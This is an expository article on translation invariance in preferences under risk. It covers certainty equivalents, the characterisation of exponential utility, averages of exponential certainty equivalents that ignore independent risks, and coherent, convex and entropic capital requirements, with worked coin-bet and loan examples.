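Let R(X) be the smallest m for which X + m is in the set. Under translation invariance, X + m ≽ 0 exactly when C(X) + m ≥ 0, so R(X) = −C(X). Ranking payoffs from the lowest R to the highest reproduces the man's order, so an observer who knew only which payoffs he accepts could work out how he ranks any two payoffs. For the coin bet, the observer would subtract the same amount from both payoffs until reaching the edge of the set at (62.01, −37.99), and conclude that R = −37.99.

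The same procedure fails for the woman with logarithmic utility. At a wealth of 100, the buying price derived from her acceptance set is higher for the coin bet than for the long shot. But if she could have either bet for free, she would choose the long shot.

Her acceptance set also changes with her wealth. If someone's decisions to accept or reject payoffs never depend on wealth, the order must be translation invariant. Suppose a person owns C(X) and is offered X − C(X). Accepting leaves her with X, which is exactly as good as C(X), so the offer is only just acceptable. By assumption, it is also only just acceptable when she owns C(X) + m, so X + m ~ C(X) + m. Adding m to X therefore raises its certainty equivalent by m.

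Hamel starts with the set instead of the order. Suppose a regulator decides which financial positions are acceptable. Hamel proves that R is then a monotone, cash-additive risk measure, and that the acceptable positions are exactly those with R(X) ≤ 0, provided that the set meets these conditions:

- A position that is never worse than an acceptable one in any state is also acceptable.
- At least one sure sum is acceptable.
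- Withdrawing enough cash makes any position unacceptable.
- If a position is acceptable with any extra sum, however small, it is acceptable without one.

The last condition ensures that a smallest sufficient sum exists. A regulator who accepted only positions that gain money in every state would violate it. This regulator would reject the coin bet, which pays 0 on tails, but would accept it with any positive sum added, so no sufficient sum would be the smallest.

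The value of R depends on the regulator's standard. If the regulator accepts every position that cannot lose money, R is 0 for the coin bet. If it accepts every position whose expected value is at least zero, R is −50. Hamel also allows R to be infinite. Under the first standard, for example, no amount of cash would make a position with unlimited losses acceptable. Such a position has no certainty equivalent, so an order that includes one is not secular.

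### How much the value can change

If the order is also statewise monotone, the certainty equivalent cannot change by more than the largest change in the payoff. Suppose that X and Y never differ by more than d in any state. Then X is never lower than Y − d and never higher than Y + d. By statewise monotonicity, C(X) lies between C(Y − d) and C(Y + d). By translation invariance, these limits are C(Y) − d and C(Y) + d. Therefore

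|C(X) − C(Y)| ≤ d.

This limits the effect of mistakes. If an analyst gets every payoff right to within 1, the certainty equivalent will also be right to within 1. For the man with exponential utility, raising the coin bet's prize from 100 to 101 raises its certainty equivalent from 37.99 to 38.26.

The bound can fail if the order is not translation invariant. Lewandowski gives an example of a utility function with a slope of 2 below 1 and ½ above it. For someone with this utility function and no other money, an even chance of 5 or 0 is worth 1. Adding 1 to both outcomes raises its value by 2.5, to 3.5.

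Statewise monotonicity is necessary too. Suppose someone values every payoff at its expected value minus a tenth of its variance. This order is monotone, secular and translation invariant, but it is not statewise monotone. The coin bet is worth 50 − 250 = −200 to this person, who would pay 200 to get rid of it even though it cannot lose money. Raising the prize to 101 lowers the bet's value to about −204.5.

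Because of the bound, small changes in a payoff cannot make its value jump. *Conditional divergence risk measures* (2022) derives this kind of continuity from monotonicity and translation invariance, for valuations that depend on the information a person already has. The value can jump if an order is statewise monotone but not translation invariant, as with the man who hates losing money. He values any payoff that can lose money at its worst outcome, so changing the coin bet's payoff on tails from 0 to −0.01 reduces its value to him from 50 to −0.01.

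### The choice of money

The number assigned to a risk depends on what counts as a sure sum. Suppose the man with exponential utility owes 100 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. He needs 62.01 in cash to make this position acceptable. If he holds his reserve in a foreign currency instead, the amount depends on how the exchange rate moves with the coin:

| One unit of the reserve is worth | Units needed |
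|---|---|
| 1 on heads, 1 on tails (cash) | 62.01 |
| 1.2 on heads, 0.8 on tails | 57.25 |
| 0.8 on heads, 1.2 on tails | 69.12 |

A unit of each reserve is worth 1 on average, but he needs fewer units of the currency that is valuable when he has to pay. *Risk Measures on Lipschitz Spaces* (2026) allows for such cases by replacing cash with a reference payoff S, so the capital requirement is the smallest m for which X + mS is acceptable. The paper shows that a convex risk measure of this kind can still be recovered from its acceptance set.

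An order can be translation invariant in one currency and not in another. A fixed amount of foreign currency is a random payoff in the man's own money, so adding it to two options can change his choice between them. The date of payment also matters, so Hamel measures payoffs in discounted units. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the 62.01 that the man needs a year from now would cost him 59.06 today.

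### Why the values of two risks do not simply add up

Translation invariance determines what happens when we add a sure sum to a risk, but not what happens when we add another risk. The man values one coin bet at 37.99, so two separate bets have a combined value of 75.98. What he would pay for both together depends on how they are related:

| Two bets, each paying 100 or 0 | Value of the pair |
|---|---|
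| Both pay on heads of the same coin | 56.62 |
| They depend on two independent coins | 75.98 |
| One pays on heads and the other on tails of the same coin | 100 |

When both bets pay on heads, the second doubles the man's risk. Lewandowski proves that anyone with an increasing and strictly concave utility function would pay less for n copies of a bet than n times the price of one. When the bets pay on opposite sides of the coin, the risks cancel and the man receives 100 for certain.

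A stronger requirement would be that adding the same payoff, even a random one, to both options never changes the choice. Maccheroni and colleagues show that the only monotone, law invariant order with this property ranks payoffs by expected value. They trace this result to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in 1931.

The coin illustrates the proof. A ticket that pays 50 on heads is as good as one that pays 50 on tails, because the order is law invariant. Subtracting the tails ticket from both sides shows that a bet that wins 50 on heads and loses 50 on tails is exactly as good as nothing. Adding a sure 50 to both sides then shows that a bet that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails is exactly as good as a sure 50. The argument extends to other risks because, as Maccheroni and colleagues prove, every payoff with an expected value of zero has the same distribution as the difference between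 two identically distributed payoffs.

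## Which preferences are translation invariant?

Among people who follow expected utility, only those with linear or exponential utility have translation invariant preferences. Outside expected utility, many preferences are translation invariant, but most of these are ruled out if choices must also stay the same when the same independent risk is added to both options.

### Expected utility leaves two kinds of utility function

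Suppose a person ranks payoffs by the expected value of an increasing utility function u, and her order is translation invariant. Pick any sure sum m. Adding m to every payoff and then ranking by u gives the same result as ranking the original payoffs by the function u(x + m). Translation invariance means that this ranking is her original one, so u(x + m) and u(x) describe the same preferences. A utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so there are numbers α(m) > 0 and β(m) with

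u(x + m) = α(m)·u(x) + β(m) for every x.

We can choose the zero point so that u(0) = 0. Setting x = 0 then gives β(m) = u(m), so u(x + m) = α(m)·u(x) + u(m). Since x + m is the same as m + x, we can also swap the two letters on the right. Equating both versions gives

u(x)·[α(m) − 1] = u(m)·[α(x) − 1].

If α(m) = 1 for every m, then u(x + m) = u(x) + u(m). The only increasing functions with this property are straight lines through the origin, so the person is risk neutral.

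If α(m) differs from 1 for some m, we can divide by α(m) − 1 to get u(x) = c·[α(x) − 1] for some constant c. Substituting this into the formula for u(x + m) gives α(x + m) = α(x)·α(m). Because u is increasing, α is either always increasing or always decreasing, and the only such functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials. So α(x) = exp(−ax) for some nonzero a. When a is positive, u is the exponential utility function −exp(−ax), up to the choice of zero point and unit. When a is negative, u curves upwards and the person enjoys risk.

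Linear and exponential utility functions both give translation invariant orders. Adding m to every payoff raises each payoff's expected linear utility by the same amount and multiplies each payoff's expected exponential utility by exp(−am), so the ranking does not change in either case.

Calculus gives a shorter proof for smooth utility functions. Translation invariance makes the risk premium for every small risk independent of wealth, so absolute risk aversion −u''/u' must be a constant a. The logarithm of u' then has slope −a everywhere, so u' is proportional to exp(−ax). Integrating gives exponential utility, or linear utility if a = 0.

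### From averages to utility

The result began as a theorem about averages, before modern expected utility theory. In 1929 the geometer Oscar Chisini defined a mean as the number that can replace every item in a list without changing some total of interest. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti’s Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, illustrate this with a population that grows by 1.2, 0.2 and 0.8 per cent in three successive years. The mean growth rate is about 0.73 per cent, because three years at that rate produce the same total growth. A certainty equivalent is a mean in this sense, because it can replace every possible payoff without changing expected utility.

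Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo each proved the basic theorem in 1930. Aczél lists their conditions in *On Mean Values*. The mean must be continuous and symmetric, rise with each number, and equal x when every number is x. It must also be associative, which means that replacing some of the numbers by their own mean leaves the overall mean unchanged. Every mean that meets these conditions has the form φ⁻¹(average of φ(x)) for some increasing function φ. With φ(x) = x this is the ordinary average, and with φ(x) = ln x it is the geometric mean.

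In 1931 de Finetti extended the theorem from lists of numbers to probability distributions. He also proved that if such a mean rises by m whenever every outcome rises by m, then φ must be linear or exponential. If we read φ as a utility function, the mean is a certainty equivalent and his result is the theorem proved above. Associativity plays the role that independence plays in expected utility theory. Muliere and Parmigiani (1993), in *Utility and Means in the 1930s*, relate these results to the theories of Frank Ramsey and of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and conclude that the results anticipated key ideas in current theories of rational choice.

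Later work on choice led to the same utility functions. Pfanzagl derived them in 1959 from the axiom he called consistency, and Pratt derived them in 1964 from constant absolute risk aversion.

### Recovering the probabilities

All these proofs take the probabilities as given, but Skiadas (2016), in *Scale or Translation Invariant Additive Preferences*, does not. He considers a person who ranks random payoffs by scoring the payoff in each state and adding the scores. The scoring function can differ from state to state, and the ranking is continuous and increasing. He proves that such a ranking is translation invariant exactly when it follows expected utility with constant absolute risk aversion, which includes risk neutrality. The ranking determines both the probabilities and the coefficient of risk aversion.

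A coin toss shows why. Let the total score be v(x) + w(y), where x is the payoff on heads and y the payoff on tails. Adding m to both payoffs must leave the ranking unchanged, so it has to rescale v and w by the same factor. If it rescaled only v, the person would begin to trade money on heads for money on tails at a different rate. By the earlier argument, v and w are then exponential functions with the same a, and they can differ only in their weights:

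−p·exp(−ax) − q·exp(−ay).

Rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 turns them into probabilities.

These probabilities need not be what the person believes. Suppose a man with an absolute risk aversion of 0.01 knows that a coin is fair, but he already has a contract under which he loses 69.31 if it lands heads. Since exp(0.6931) = 2, that loss doubles the weight he gives to extra money on heads. He chooses among new payoffs as a man with no such contract would if he thought heads had probability 2/3. A ticket that pays 100 on heads is worth 54.72 to him, and a ticket that pays 100 on tails is worth 23.66. An observer who sees only his choices cannot tell whether he thinks heads is more likely or needs the money more when heads comes up.

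### The exponential certainty equivalent

With exponential utility, the certainty equivalent solves exp(−aC) = E[exp(−aX)], so

C(X) = −(1/a)·ln E[exp(−aX)].

The table gives its value for the coin bet that pays 100 or 0.

| Absolute risk aversion a | Certainty equivalent of the coin bet |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 93.07 |
| −0.01 | 62.01 |
| 0 (linear utility) | 50 |
| 0.01 | 37.99 |
| 0.1 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

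As a grows, the certainty equivalent approaches the worst outcome, and as a falls towards minus infinity it approaches the best one.

The formula also explains why the man with a = 0.01 values two independent coin bets at exactly twice as much as one. When X and Y are independent, the expected value of exp(−aX)·exp(−aY) is the product of the expected values of the two factors. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y).

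These properties make exponential utility convenient in applied work. Economists who estimate risk aversion from households' insurance choices often don't know how rich the households are or what other risks they face. As *Monotone additive statistics* points out, exponential utility makes both irrelevant, as long as the other risks are independent of the insured one.

Translation invariance also simplifies decisions made over time. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* studies a person selling a house. She receives one offer after another and pays for maintenance until she accepts one. With most utility functions, the lowest offer she should accept depends on how much she has already spent. With exponential utility, past spending multiplies the expected utility of accepting and of waiting by the same factor, so she can ignore what she has spent.

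For a normally distributed payoff, whose probabilities follow the bell curve, the formula becomes very simple. If the payoff has mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−aX)] = exp(−aμ + a²σ²/2), and therefore

C(X) = μ − (a/2)·σ².

With exponential utility, Pratt's approximation for small risks is exact for normal payoffs, however large the risk. A normal payoff with the same mean (50) and variance (2,500) as the coin bet is worth 37.5 to the man with a = 0.01, slightly less than the coin bet's 37.99.

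For other payoffs, the formula can break down. Suppose this man faces a loss that exceeds any sum L with probability exp(−L/θ), so that the average loss is θ. His certainty equivalent is 100·ln(1 − θ/100):

| Average loss θ | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| 50 | −69 |
| 90 | −230 |
| 99 | −461 |
| 100 or more | none |

He would pay 230 to avoid an average loss of 90, and any sum to avoid an average loss of 100. Large losses become rarer at a rate of 1/θ while their disutility grows at a rate of a, so the expected disutility is infinite once a reaches 1/θ. Making him less risk averse would keep it finite for this loss, but not for a log-normal loss, whose thicker tails make it infinite for every positive a.

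### Rules outside expected utility

Translation invariance alone is a much weaker condition than these results suggest. A manager might judge each project by the largest sum that it has at least a 90 per cent chance of reaching or exceeding. She would value the coin bet at 0, the half-insured bet at 25 and a sure 50 at 50. This sum is a quantile of the payoff, and adding m to every outcome raises it by m, so her order is translation invariant. It also does not depend on how bad the worst tenth of outcomes might be.

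Yaari proposed a less extreme alternative in 1987, which he called the dual theory of choice under risk. Expected utility transforms the payoffs and leaves the probabilities alone, and Yaari's theory does the reverse. It values a payoff as follows:

1. Start with the worst outcome.
2. For each step up to the next outcome, multiply the size of the step by g(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that far.
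3. Add up the results.

The function g rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. If g(p) = p, the total is the expected value.

A woman with g(p) = 0.6p + 0.4p² has g(½) = 0.4, so she values the coin bet at 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40. This puts a weight of 0.6 on the worse outcome and 0.4 on the better one. If 576 is added to both outcomes, the starting point rises to 576 and the step is still 100, so her certainty equivalent rises by exactly 576, to 616. Multiplying the payoffs by ten makes every step ten times as large, so her order is scale invariant too.

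Under expected utility, someone who always prefers a payoff's expected value to the payoff itself also prefers any less risky payoff to a riskier one with the same mean. In Yaari's theory, someone can have the first preference without the second. Maccheroni and colleagues note that the first requires only that g(p) never exceeds p, while the second requires g to be convex. Suppose g(¼) = 0.2 and g(½) = 0.25, and g stays at or below p everywhere. An even chance of 50 is worth 12.5, and a one-in-four chance of 100 is worth 20. Both have an expected value of 25, and the person prefers the riskier one, even though she would never pay more than the expected value for any payoff.

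Safra and Segal (1998), in *Constant risk aversion*, study orders that are both translation invariant and scale invariant. By combining this requirement with other axioms, they derive several families of preferences. One is a form of disappointment aversion, in which a person gives extra weight to outcomes that fall short of what the payoff is worth to her. If she counts these shortfalls double, the coin bet's value c satisfies

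½·(100 − c) = 2 · ½·c,

so c = 33.33. The value c acts as a reference point, but Safra and Segal's axioms don't mention one. It comes from the payoff itself and moves up by m when the outcomes do, which is why the order is translation invariant.

### Two ways to penalise spread

Another rule values a payoff at its mean minus its standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Like the earlier rule that subtracts a tenth of the variance, it is monotone, secular and translation invariant but not statewise monotone. For example, a 10 per cent chance of receiving 1 has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so its value is −0.2. Someone who followed this rule would pay to get rid of that chance, even though it could not lose them money.

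Reducing the penalty does not solve the problem. If we subtract k times the standard deviation from the mean, a chance p of winning 1 has a negative value whenever p is below k²/(1 + k²). Even with k = 0.1, a free ticket has a negative value if its chance of winning is below about 1 per cent. This happens because the standard deviation for a rare prize is roughly the square root of p, which is much larger than p itself.

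The mean difference, a measure of spread that the statistician Corrado Gini introduced in 1912, avoids this. It is the average distance between two independent draws from the same distribution. For the coin bet it is 50, because two draws differ by 100 half the time. Cifarelli and Regazzini report that de Finetti and a co-author named Paciello found in 1930 that it equals twice the integral of F(x)·(1 − F(x)), where F(x) is the probability that the payoff is at most x. It follows that Yaari's rule with g(p) = 0.6p + 0.4p² equals the mean minus one fifth of the mean difference. The coin bet is worth 50 − 10 = 40, as before. The 10 per cent chance of 1 has a mean difference of 0.18, so it is worth 0.1 − 0.036 = 0.064. When the chance p of winning 1 is small, the mean difference is about 2p, which shrinks as fast as the mean does, so a small enough penalty never makes a free ticket unattractive.

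### Adding random sums to both options

Quantiles, Yaari's rule and disappointment aversion have little in common apart from translation invariance, and the 2021 version of *Monotone additive statistics* observes that no single formula covers them all. Fewer orders remain if we require the choice to stay the same when we add other things to both options, not just a fixed sum. The table shows which orders remain as we allow more kinds of additions. It covers orders that respect first-order stochastic dominance and give every payoff a certainty equivalent.

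| What can be added to both options | Orders that remain |
|---|---|
| Any sure sum | A wide class with no common formula |
| Any sure sum and any bounded, independent risk with mean zero | Weighted averages of exponential certainty equivalents |
| Any independent risk, including thick-tailed ones | Expected value |
| Any risk at all | Expected value |

The woman with Yaari's preferences shows why the first two rows differ. She values the coin bet at 40, so she prefers a sure 42. Suppose she must also bet on a second, independent coin, on which she wins or loses 50. If she takes the sure 42, her total is 92 or −8, which is worth −8 + 0.4 × 100 = 32. If she takes the coin bet, her total is −50, 50 or 150, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Since g(¾) = 0.675 and g(¼) = 0.175, this is worth −50 + 67.5 + 17.5 = 35. She now prefers the coin bet, so adding the same independent bet to both options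 has reversed her preference.

### Which orders ignore independent risks?

An order that ignores independent background risks has an additive certainty equivalent. To see this, let X and Y be independent. Since X ~ C(X), adding Y to both sides gives X + Y ~ C(X) + Y. Since Y ~ C(Y), adding the sure sum C(X) gives C(X) + Y ~ C(X) + C(Y). By transitivity,

C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y).

It doesn't matter whether we require this for all independent risks or only for sure sums and risks with mean zero, because every risk is the sum of its mean and a risk with mean zero.

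Xiaosheng Mu, Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz found all the certainty equivalents with this property in *Monotone additive statistics*, which *Econometrica* published in 2024. Write Cₐ(X) for the exponential certainty equivalent with risk aversion a. Let C₀ be the expected value, and let a = ∞ and a = −∞ stand for the worst and the best outcome. For bounded payoffs, an order that respects first-order dominance and gives every payoff a certainty equivalent ignores independent risks exactly when

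C(X) = ∫ Cₐ(X) dμ(a),

where μ is a set of weights on the values of a that add up to 1. The order determines the weights uniquely. The theorem settled a question that four researchers in actuarial science had asked in 2004, whether exponential valuations are the only additive measures of risk. They are, apart from their weighted averages.

These averages qualify because each Cₐ is additive. It is harder to show that nothing else does. The proof uses the fact that adding the same independent risk to two payoffs can make one dominate the other, even if neither did before. For example, let X pay 100 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, and let Y be equally likely to take any value between −60 and 40. Neither dominates the other, because X is more likely to pay more than 40, but Y is more likely to pay more than 0, with probability 2/5 against 1/3. Now add to each an independent coin toss that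 wins or loses 20. The total is above 20 with probability 1/3 for X and only 1/5 for Y, and X also does at least as well at every other threshold, so X now dominates Y. Anyone who respects dominance, and whose preferences don't change when the same independent risk is added to both options, must therefore like X at least as much as Y even without the coin toss.

The central step of the proof shows that this trick works if Cₐ(X) is greater than Cₐ(Y) for every a, including the two infinite values. In that case, some bounded, independent risk makes X dominate Y when added to both. The proof builds this risk from a very wide bell curve with its tails cut off. This result means that C must agree with the exponential valuations whenever they all rank X and Y the same way.

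To finish, we treat the values Cₐ(X) as a list with one entry for each a. C(X) depends only on this list. Adding an independent risk Y to X adds their lists entry by entry, and C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y). C also never falls when every entry rises, and it equals m when every entry is m. By a standard theorem of analysis, these properties imply that C is a weighted average of the entries.

### What the averages look like

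Suppose a woman gives half the weight to the exponential certainty equivalent with a = 0.01 and half to the expected value. She values the coin bet at ½ × 37.99 + ½ × 50, which is about 44. If she also has to bet on the independent coin that wins or loses 50, the value of each of her options falls by about 6, so her choices stay the same.

Her preferences do not follow expected utility. The coin bet and a sure 43.995 are equally good to her, so under expected utility an even chance of getting one or the other would also be worth 43.995. She values that chance at 43.97, which violates the independence axiom. Weighted averages satisfy independence only when all the weight is on a single value of a.

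An observer who saw only her choices among normally distributed payoffs could not detect this. For such payoffs, if the weights cover only a limited range of a, every weighted average equals the mean minus half the variance times the average a. Her average a is 0.005, so she ranks normal payoffs exactly as a person with exponential utility and that coefficient would. But she values the coin bet at 44.0, while that person values it at 43.8.

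A person with these preferences is risk averse exactly when she gives no weight to negative values of a. Giving weight to both positive and negative values can explain why the same people buy insurance and lottery tickets, a puzzle that Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage discussed in 1948. Suppose a man gives equal weight to a = 0.01 and a = −0.01. He values a 1 per cent risk of losing 100 at −1.17 and a 1 per cent chance of winning 100 at 1.17, so at any level of wealth he would pay 1 to insure fully against the loss and 1 for the lottery ticket.

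Since the weights can be spread over infinitely many values of a, the whole class is too large for most practical purposes. One way to narrow it is to require betweenness, a weaker condition than independence. It requires that, when two payoffs are equally good, any chance mixture of them is exactly as good as either. *Monotone additive statistics* proves that only a two-parameter family remains:

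C(X) = β·C₍bβ₎(X) + (1 − β)·C₍−b(1−β)₎(X),

where β lies between 0 and 1 and b is zero or more. The subscripts are the coefficients of risk aversion. The man who buys both insurance and lottery tickets belongs to this family, with β = ½ and b = 0.02. The woman who values the coin bet at 44 doesn't, because her mixture was worth less than either of its parts.

Few of these averages are also scale invariant. Multiplying all payoffs by ten changes an exponential valuation just as multiplying a by ten and then multiplying the result by ten would. The weights must therefore stay the same when every a is multiplied by any positive number, which happens only if all the weight is on zero and the two infinite values. The orders that are both scale invariant and indifferent to independent risks therefore rank payoffs by a weighted average of the worst outcome, the expected value and the best outcome.

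### When only expected value remains

The theorem depends on the background risks being bounded, or at least not too thick-tailed. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz showed in 2020 that if X has a higher expected value than Y, then X plus some independent risk, possibly with very thick tails, dominates Y plus the same risk. A person who respects dominance and ignores all independent risks would therefore have to rank payoffs by expected value, and so prefer the coin bet to a sure 49.9. This holds even if every background risk has finite moments of all orders, as a log-normal risk does. If we also allow payoffs without a finite mean, no certainty equivalent meets the conditions.

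Whether someone can be risk averse and still ignore independent background risks depends on how extreme those risks can be. The exponential formula also supports this conclusion, since it gives no finite value to payoffs with thick-tailed losses.

Allowing the added risk to depend on the options has the same effect as allowing thick tails. The proof with the two coin tickets showed that a person who ignores every common risk must rank payoffs by expected value. Maccheroni and colleagues show that a seemingly weaker requirement implies the same ranking: whenever f first-order dominates g, the person likes w + f at least as much as w + g, whatever risk w she already bears. If f and g have the same distribution, each weakly dominates the other, so she must be indifferent between w + f and w + g. The wine grower would then have no reason to prefer rain insurance to an equally likely payout of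 the same size in a drought, although only the insurance would offset the loss of a harvest to rain. Someone who doesn't care whether a payoff offsets her existing risks has no motive to insure, and must be risk neutral.

Requiring a valuation to add up for all uncorrelated risks, not only independent ones, is too restrictive. Two risks can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, for example when one is large whenever the other is far from its mean in either direction. According to *Monotone additive statistics*, work by Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique implies that, with finitely many states, the expected value is the only monotone valuation that adds up for all uncorrelated risks.

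### Ignoring wealth and ignoring risk are different things

Wealth invariance and risk invariance are equivalent for monotone expected utility preferences, but outside expected utility neither implies the other. The wealth of the woman with Yaari's preferences doesn't affect her choice, but the second coin does. The same can happen to people who rank payoffs by their median.

For the opposite case, the 2021 version of *Monotone additive statistics* gives the example of a person who scores each payoff by

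(E[X])³ + Cₐ(X).

An independent risk with mean zero leaves the first term unchanged and shifts the second by the same amount for both options, so it never affects her choice. A sure sum can affect it, because cubing makes differences in expected value matter more as she gets richer. Measure money in hundreds and let a = 1, which is the same as a = 0.01 per single unit of money:

| | Coin bet | Sure 45 |
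|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing added | 0.505 | 0.541 |
| Score with 500 added to both | 171.755 | 167.329 |

She prefers the sure 45 at first, and the coin bet once both options include the extra 500.

The paper also describes all the orders that ignore independent risks with mean zero. It assumes that the order is continuous, that it favours less risky payoffs, and that an even chance of winning or losing a sum becomes as bad as any given loss if the sum is large enough. Each such order scores a payoff by adding a nondecreasing function of its expected value to a weighted average of its exponential certainty equivalents with positive a. A person with these preferences reacts to wealth only through the expected-value term. If that term's function is a straight line, her choices do not depend on wealth.

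### Payoffs in several goods

*Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (Mark Whitmeyer, July 2026) extends the theorem on independent risks to payoffs that consist of several goods. Suppose a farmer will harvest either 100 sacks of wheat or 100 sacks of olives, with equal probability. We can measure the harvest's value in baskets, each with one sack of wheat and one of olives. If the farmer values a sack of either crop at half a basket when there is no risk, the harvest is worth 50 baskets whichever crop it turns out to be, the same as a sure harvest of 50 sacks of each.

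It may seem that the farmer should be indifferent between them, but a household that needs both crops may prefer the sure harvest. The theorem allows for this preference. If the order respects dominance and ignores independent risks, its certainty equivalent is

C(X) = ∫ Cₐ(q·X) dm(a,q).

Here q is a set of prices for the goods, at which one basket always costs 1, and q·X is the value of the harvest at those prices, which is a single random number. The formula takes the exponential certainty equivalent of q·X, then averages the results over values of a and q with the weights m.

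The average of the prices has to match the farmer's valuation of sure harvests, but the prices can vary around that average. The table compares two farmers who both have a = 0.01 and value sure harvests the same way. The first uses a price of ½ for each crop. The second gives half the weight to prices at which only wheat has value, and half to prices at which only olives do.

| Harvest | First farmer | Second farmer |
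|---|---|---|
| 50 sacks of each for sure | 50 | 50 |
| 100 of wheat or 100 of olives | 50 | 37.99 |
| 100 of each or nothing | 37.99 | 37.99 |

The first farmer treats the two crops as perfect substitutes, so a good wheat harvest makes up for a lack of olives. For the second, neither crop can make up for a shortage of the other. Their choices among sure harvests would never show this difference, because those choices depend only on the average prices.

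The goods can also be the incomes of different groups of people, with prices equal to the weights a planner gives each group. Or they can be incomes at different dates, with prices that reflect different discount rates. One uncertain income stream is then better than another for every such valuation only if it has the higher exponential certainty equivalent at every relevant set of prices and every value of a. For income streams without risk, a has no effect, and the test is a comparison of present values.

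## How do financial risk measures use the property?

A bank that makes risky loans has to hold some of its own money in reserve, and a regulator has to decide how much. The answer is the capital requirement R(X) of the bank's position X, and translation invariance means that cash lowers it one for one:

R(X + m) = R(X) − m.

The minus sign comes from counting gains as positive. Some papers, including *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (Shen, Van Oosten and Wang, 2024), count losses as positive, so an extra sure loss of m raises the requirement by m.

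### Coherent and convex risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a capital requirement should have:

- Monotonicity: a position that is never lower in any state needs no more capital.
- Translation invariance: R(X + m) = R(X) − m.
- Positive homogeneity: R(λX) = λR(X) for every λ ≥ 0, so a position twice as large needs twice the capital.
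- Subadditivity: R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y), so two positions held together never need more capital than they need separately.

Without subadditivity, a bank could reduce its total requirement by splitting itself into two companies.

Positive homogeneity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend, because it implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable at a million times the size. Föllmer and Schied (2002) object in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* that risk can grow faster than the size of a position, for example because a large holding is harder to sell.

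Limits on trading have the same effect. Suppose a regulator accepts only positions that cannot lose money, and a bank owes 100 if a coin lands heads. The bank can buy tickets that pay 1 on heads for 0.50 each, but only 100 are for sale. It can cover its debt by spending 50 on tickets. If it owed 200 on heads, it would need the same tickets and another 100 in cash, so doubling the debt would triple the requirement to 150.

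Föllmer and Schied therefore replaced positive homogeneity and subadditivity with a weaker condition, convexity. For every λ between 0 and 1,

R(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λR(X) + (1 − λ)R(Y).

The left side is the requirement for holding a share λ of X and the remaining share of Y. David Heath proposed the same extension independently in 2000, as did Marco Frittelli and Emanuela Rosazza Gianin in 2002. A convex risk measure is monotone, cash-invariant and convex, and a coherent one is also positively homogeneous.

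### Three measures compared

Value-at-risk at 5 per cent is the smallest sum that, added to the payoff, brings the probability of a loss to 5 per cent or less. Expected shortfall at 5 per cent is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. The entropic risk measure is minus the exponential certainty equivalent.

A bank can make a loan that earns 5 with probability 96 per cent and loses 100 with probability 4 per cent. It could instead make half of each of two such loans, whose borrowers default independently.

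| | Value-at-risk at 5% | Expected shortfall at 5% | Entropic measure, a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-invariant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statewise monotone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Law invariant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positively homogeneous | Yes | Yes | No |
| Convex | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coherent | No | Yes | No |
| Time-consistent | No | No | Yes |
| Requirement for one loan | −5 | 79 | 2.17 |
| Requirement for half of each of two loans | 47.50 | 49.18 | 0.45 |

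Value-at-risk rises when the bank diversifies. A single loan loses money only 4 per cent of the time, which is within the limit, so the bank can withdraw 5. With half of each loan, the bank loses money if either borrower defaults. The probability of that is 7.84 per cent, which is over the limit, so the bank must add 47.50, although its largest possible loss is the same and much less likely. The other two measures fall.

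Value-at-risk also does not depend on the size of rare losses. If the single loan could lose a million instead of 100, its requirement would still be −5. These faults do not always matter. For normally distributed positions, value-at-risk at 5 per cent is 1.645 standard deviations minus the mean, and it rewards diversification.

Expected shortfall is the smallest law-invariant, convex risk measure that never falls below value-at-risk, according to *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015). The Basel Committee's banking rules now use it as the standard measure of market risk, averaging losses over the worst 2.5 per cent of cases.

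This sensitivity also makes expected shortfall depend on probabilities that are hard to estimate. Overlooking a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 100,000 would lower expected shortfall at 5 per cent by about 2,000 but would usually have little effect on value-at-risk. Föllmer and Weber note that value-at-risk is robust in the classical statistical sense, while convex, law-invariant measures are not.

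The entropic requirement grows faster than the loan. If the loan were ten times as large, its expected shortfall would rise from 79 to 790, but its entropic requirement would rise from 2.17 to 678. Under the entropic measure, a small loan needs little capital because exponential utility is almost linear over small amounts.

Capital requirements change as information arrives. If one position is certain to need no more capital than another tomorrow, a time-consistent measure requires no more capital for it today. Expected shortfall can violate this. Suppose two coins are tossed one after the other, and expected shortfall is set at 50 per cent, so that a position's value is its average payoff over the worst half of outcomes. X consists of one coin bet on each coin, and Y pays 101 if the first coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails.

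| | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first toss | 50 | 1 |
| After heads on the first toss | 100 | 101 |
| After tails on the first toss | 0 | 1 |

X is better before the first toss, but Y is better after it, whatever the outcome. The entropic measure avoids such reversals because averaging exp(−aX) one toss at a time gives the same result as averaging over all the tosses at once.

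*Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (2026) studies risk measures defined by backward stochastic differential equations, which are solved backward from the final payoff to give its risk at each earlier moment. Within this class, a measure that is law invariant, time-consistent, cash-invariant and zero for a payoff of zero must be entropic.

### From acceptable mixtures to convexity

Cash invariance makes it easier to check whether a measure is convex. It is enough to know that any mixture of two acceptable positions is acceptable. The proof shifts both positions to a requirement of zero, mixes them and shifts the result back:

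1. Take any positions X and Y. By cash invariance, X + R(X) and Y + R(Y) both have a requirement of zero, so both are acceptable.
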